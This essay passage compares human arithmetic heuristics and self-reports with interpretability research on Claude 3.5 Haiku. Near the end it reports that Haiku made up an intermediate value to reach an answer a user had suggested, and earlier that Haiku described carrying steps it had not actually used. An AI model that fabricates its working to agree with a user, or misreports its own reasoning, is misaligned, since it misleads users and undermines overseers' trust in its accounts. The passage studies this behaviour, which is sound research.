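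### A toolbox of heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer believes that people rely on heuristics for many other judgements and are often right to do so. He describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple strategies that suit different situations. He uses "heuristic" to mean a whole strategy, with rules for where to look, when to stop looking and how to decide, so a person can settle a question with just one heuristic.

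His best-known example is "take the best", from a 1996 paper with Daniel Goldstein, *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. To judge which of two German cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable clue, such as whether either is the national capital. If that doesn't separate them, the person moves on to the next clue, perhaps whether either has a team in the top football league. The person chooses based on the first clue that separates the cities and ignores the rest. Another tool, tallying, involves counting the clues in favour of each city and is closer to a bag of heuristics.

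Ignoring information can improve predictions. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on 20 sets of real data. The take-the-best rule was right about 71 per cent of the time on new cases, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue. Regression did better on the cases used to fit it, but some of the patterns it learned from them were due to chance.

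Critics have asked whether people use these tools. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks reported in 2003 that only a third of their participants followed all the rules of take the best, and that many kept gathering information after the point where take the best would have stopped. A theory with enough tools can also explain almost any choice after the fact unless it predicts which tool people will use. Newell later suggested that people may instead have a single process that gathers evidence until it reaches an adjustable threshold. This process looks like take the best when the threshold is low and like weighing all the evidence when it is high.

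Siegler and Shrager's model explains how children choose a strategy for simple sums. The strength of a memory determines whether a child relies on it. Other researchers have proposed that people learn from experience which strategies succeed. Both methods of selection can be quite simple.

### Explaining an answer

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to "36 + 59", Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same separate features for rough size and last digit as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process, so the two need not match.

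People also give plausible but mistaken accounts of themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about plausible causes, much as an observer would. Haiku's explanation was of this kind, since people are taught to add by carrying.

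Simple sums may be an even closer parallel. If the counting theory is right, the 51 students who said they remembered 3 + 2 had actually counted. They would have reported none of the steps they took, whereas Haiku described steps it hadn't taken.

But people's reports about how they do arithmetic are informative. The same students took an average of 907 milliseconds when they said they had remembered the answer and 1,407 when they said they had worked it out. Across all 81 sums, how often people reported remembering the answer predicted their response times better than any property of the numbers did. People seem able to report the slow steps they attend to, such as counting aloud or carrying a digit, even if they miss the fast ones.

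We can't tell from one conversation with Haiku whether its reports are informative in this way. Researchers would need to give a model problems that it solves by different methods and check whether its descriptions change with the method. If it always describes carrying, its descriptions reflect what schoolbooks teach and aren't evidence of how the model calculates.

### Selecting, checking and combining

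Whether adults count or remember the answer to a small sum such as 3 + 2 is disputed, but remembering it wouldn't cast doubt on their ability to think. If the same standard applies to a language model, finding a stored fact or a bag of heuristics behind one answer doesn't show that the whole system can't think. The criterion has to apply to the processes that use stored facts, including how the system selects them, checks them and combines them with others.

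People do all three. They fall back on counting when their memory of an answer is weak. Campbell and Clark note that adults almost always notice their mistakes in simple multiplication, even when they answer too quickly to avoid them. In column addition, people use remembered sums as steps and let a carried digit change the next step.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has something like the first of these. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, played, it said it couldn't find a record of him. They found that features for declining to answer are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. This resembles the confidence threshold in Siegler and Shrager's model, but it depends on whether the name is familiar, which is not quite the same as whether Haiku knows the answer.

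Block could reply that his table might also contain "42, sorry, 48". So producing corrections isn't enough. They have to happen because one of the system's states conflicts with another, which again requires at least a relay.

A better reply is that people can also carry out a general procedure and explain it. Someone who has learned column addition can use pencil and paper to add two 30-digit numbers in a sum they have never seen before, and can explain why a ten in one column becomes a one in the next. Llama3-8B can't do anything comparable in a single forward pass, but a person can't do it at a glance either. Current models can use many passes to write out the sum column by column, explain why carrying works, or write and run a short program.

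However, a model's written working doesn't always show how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply a cosine by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Their tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. Researchers can test whether a model is using its written steps by editing those steps. If changing a carried 1 to a 0 lowers the next digit by one, the model is using what it wrote.
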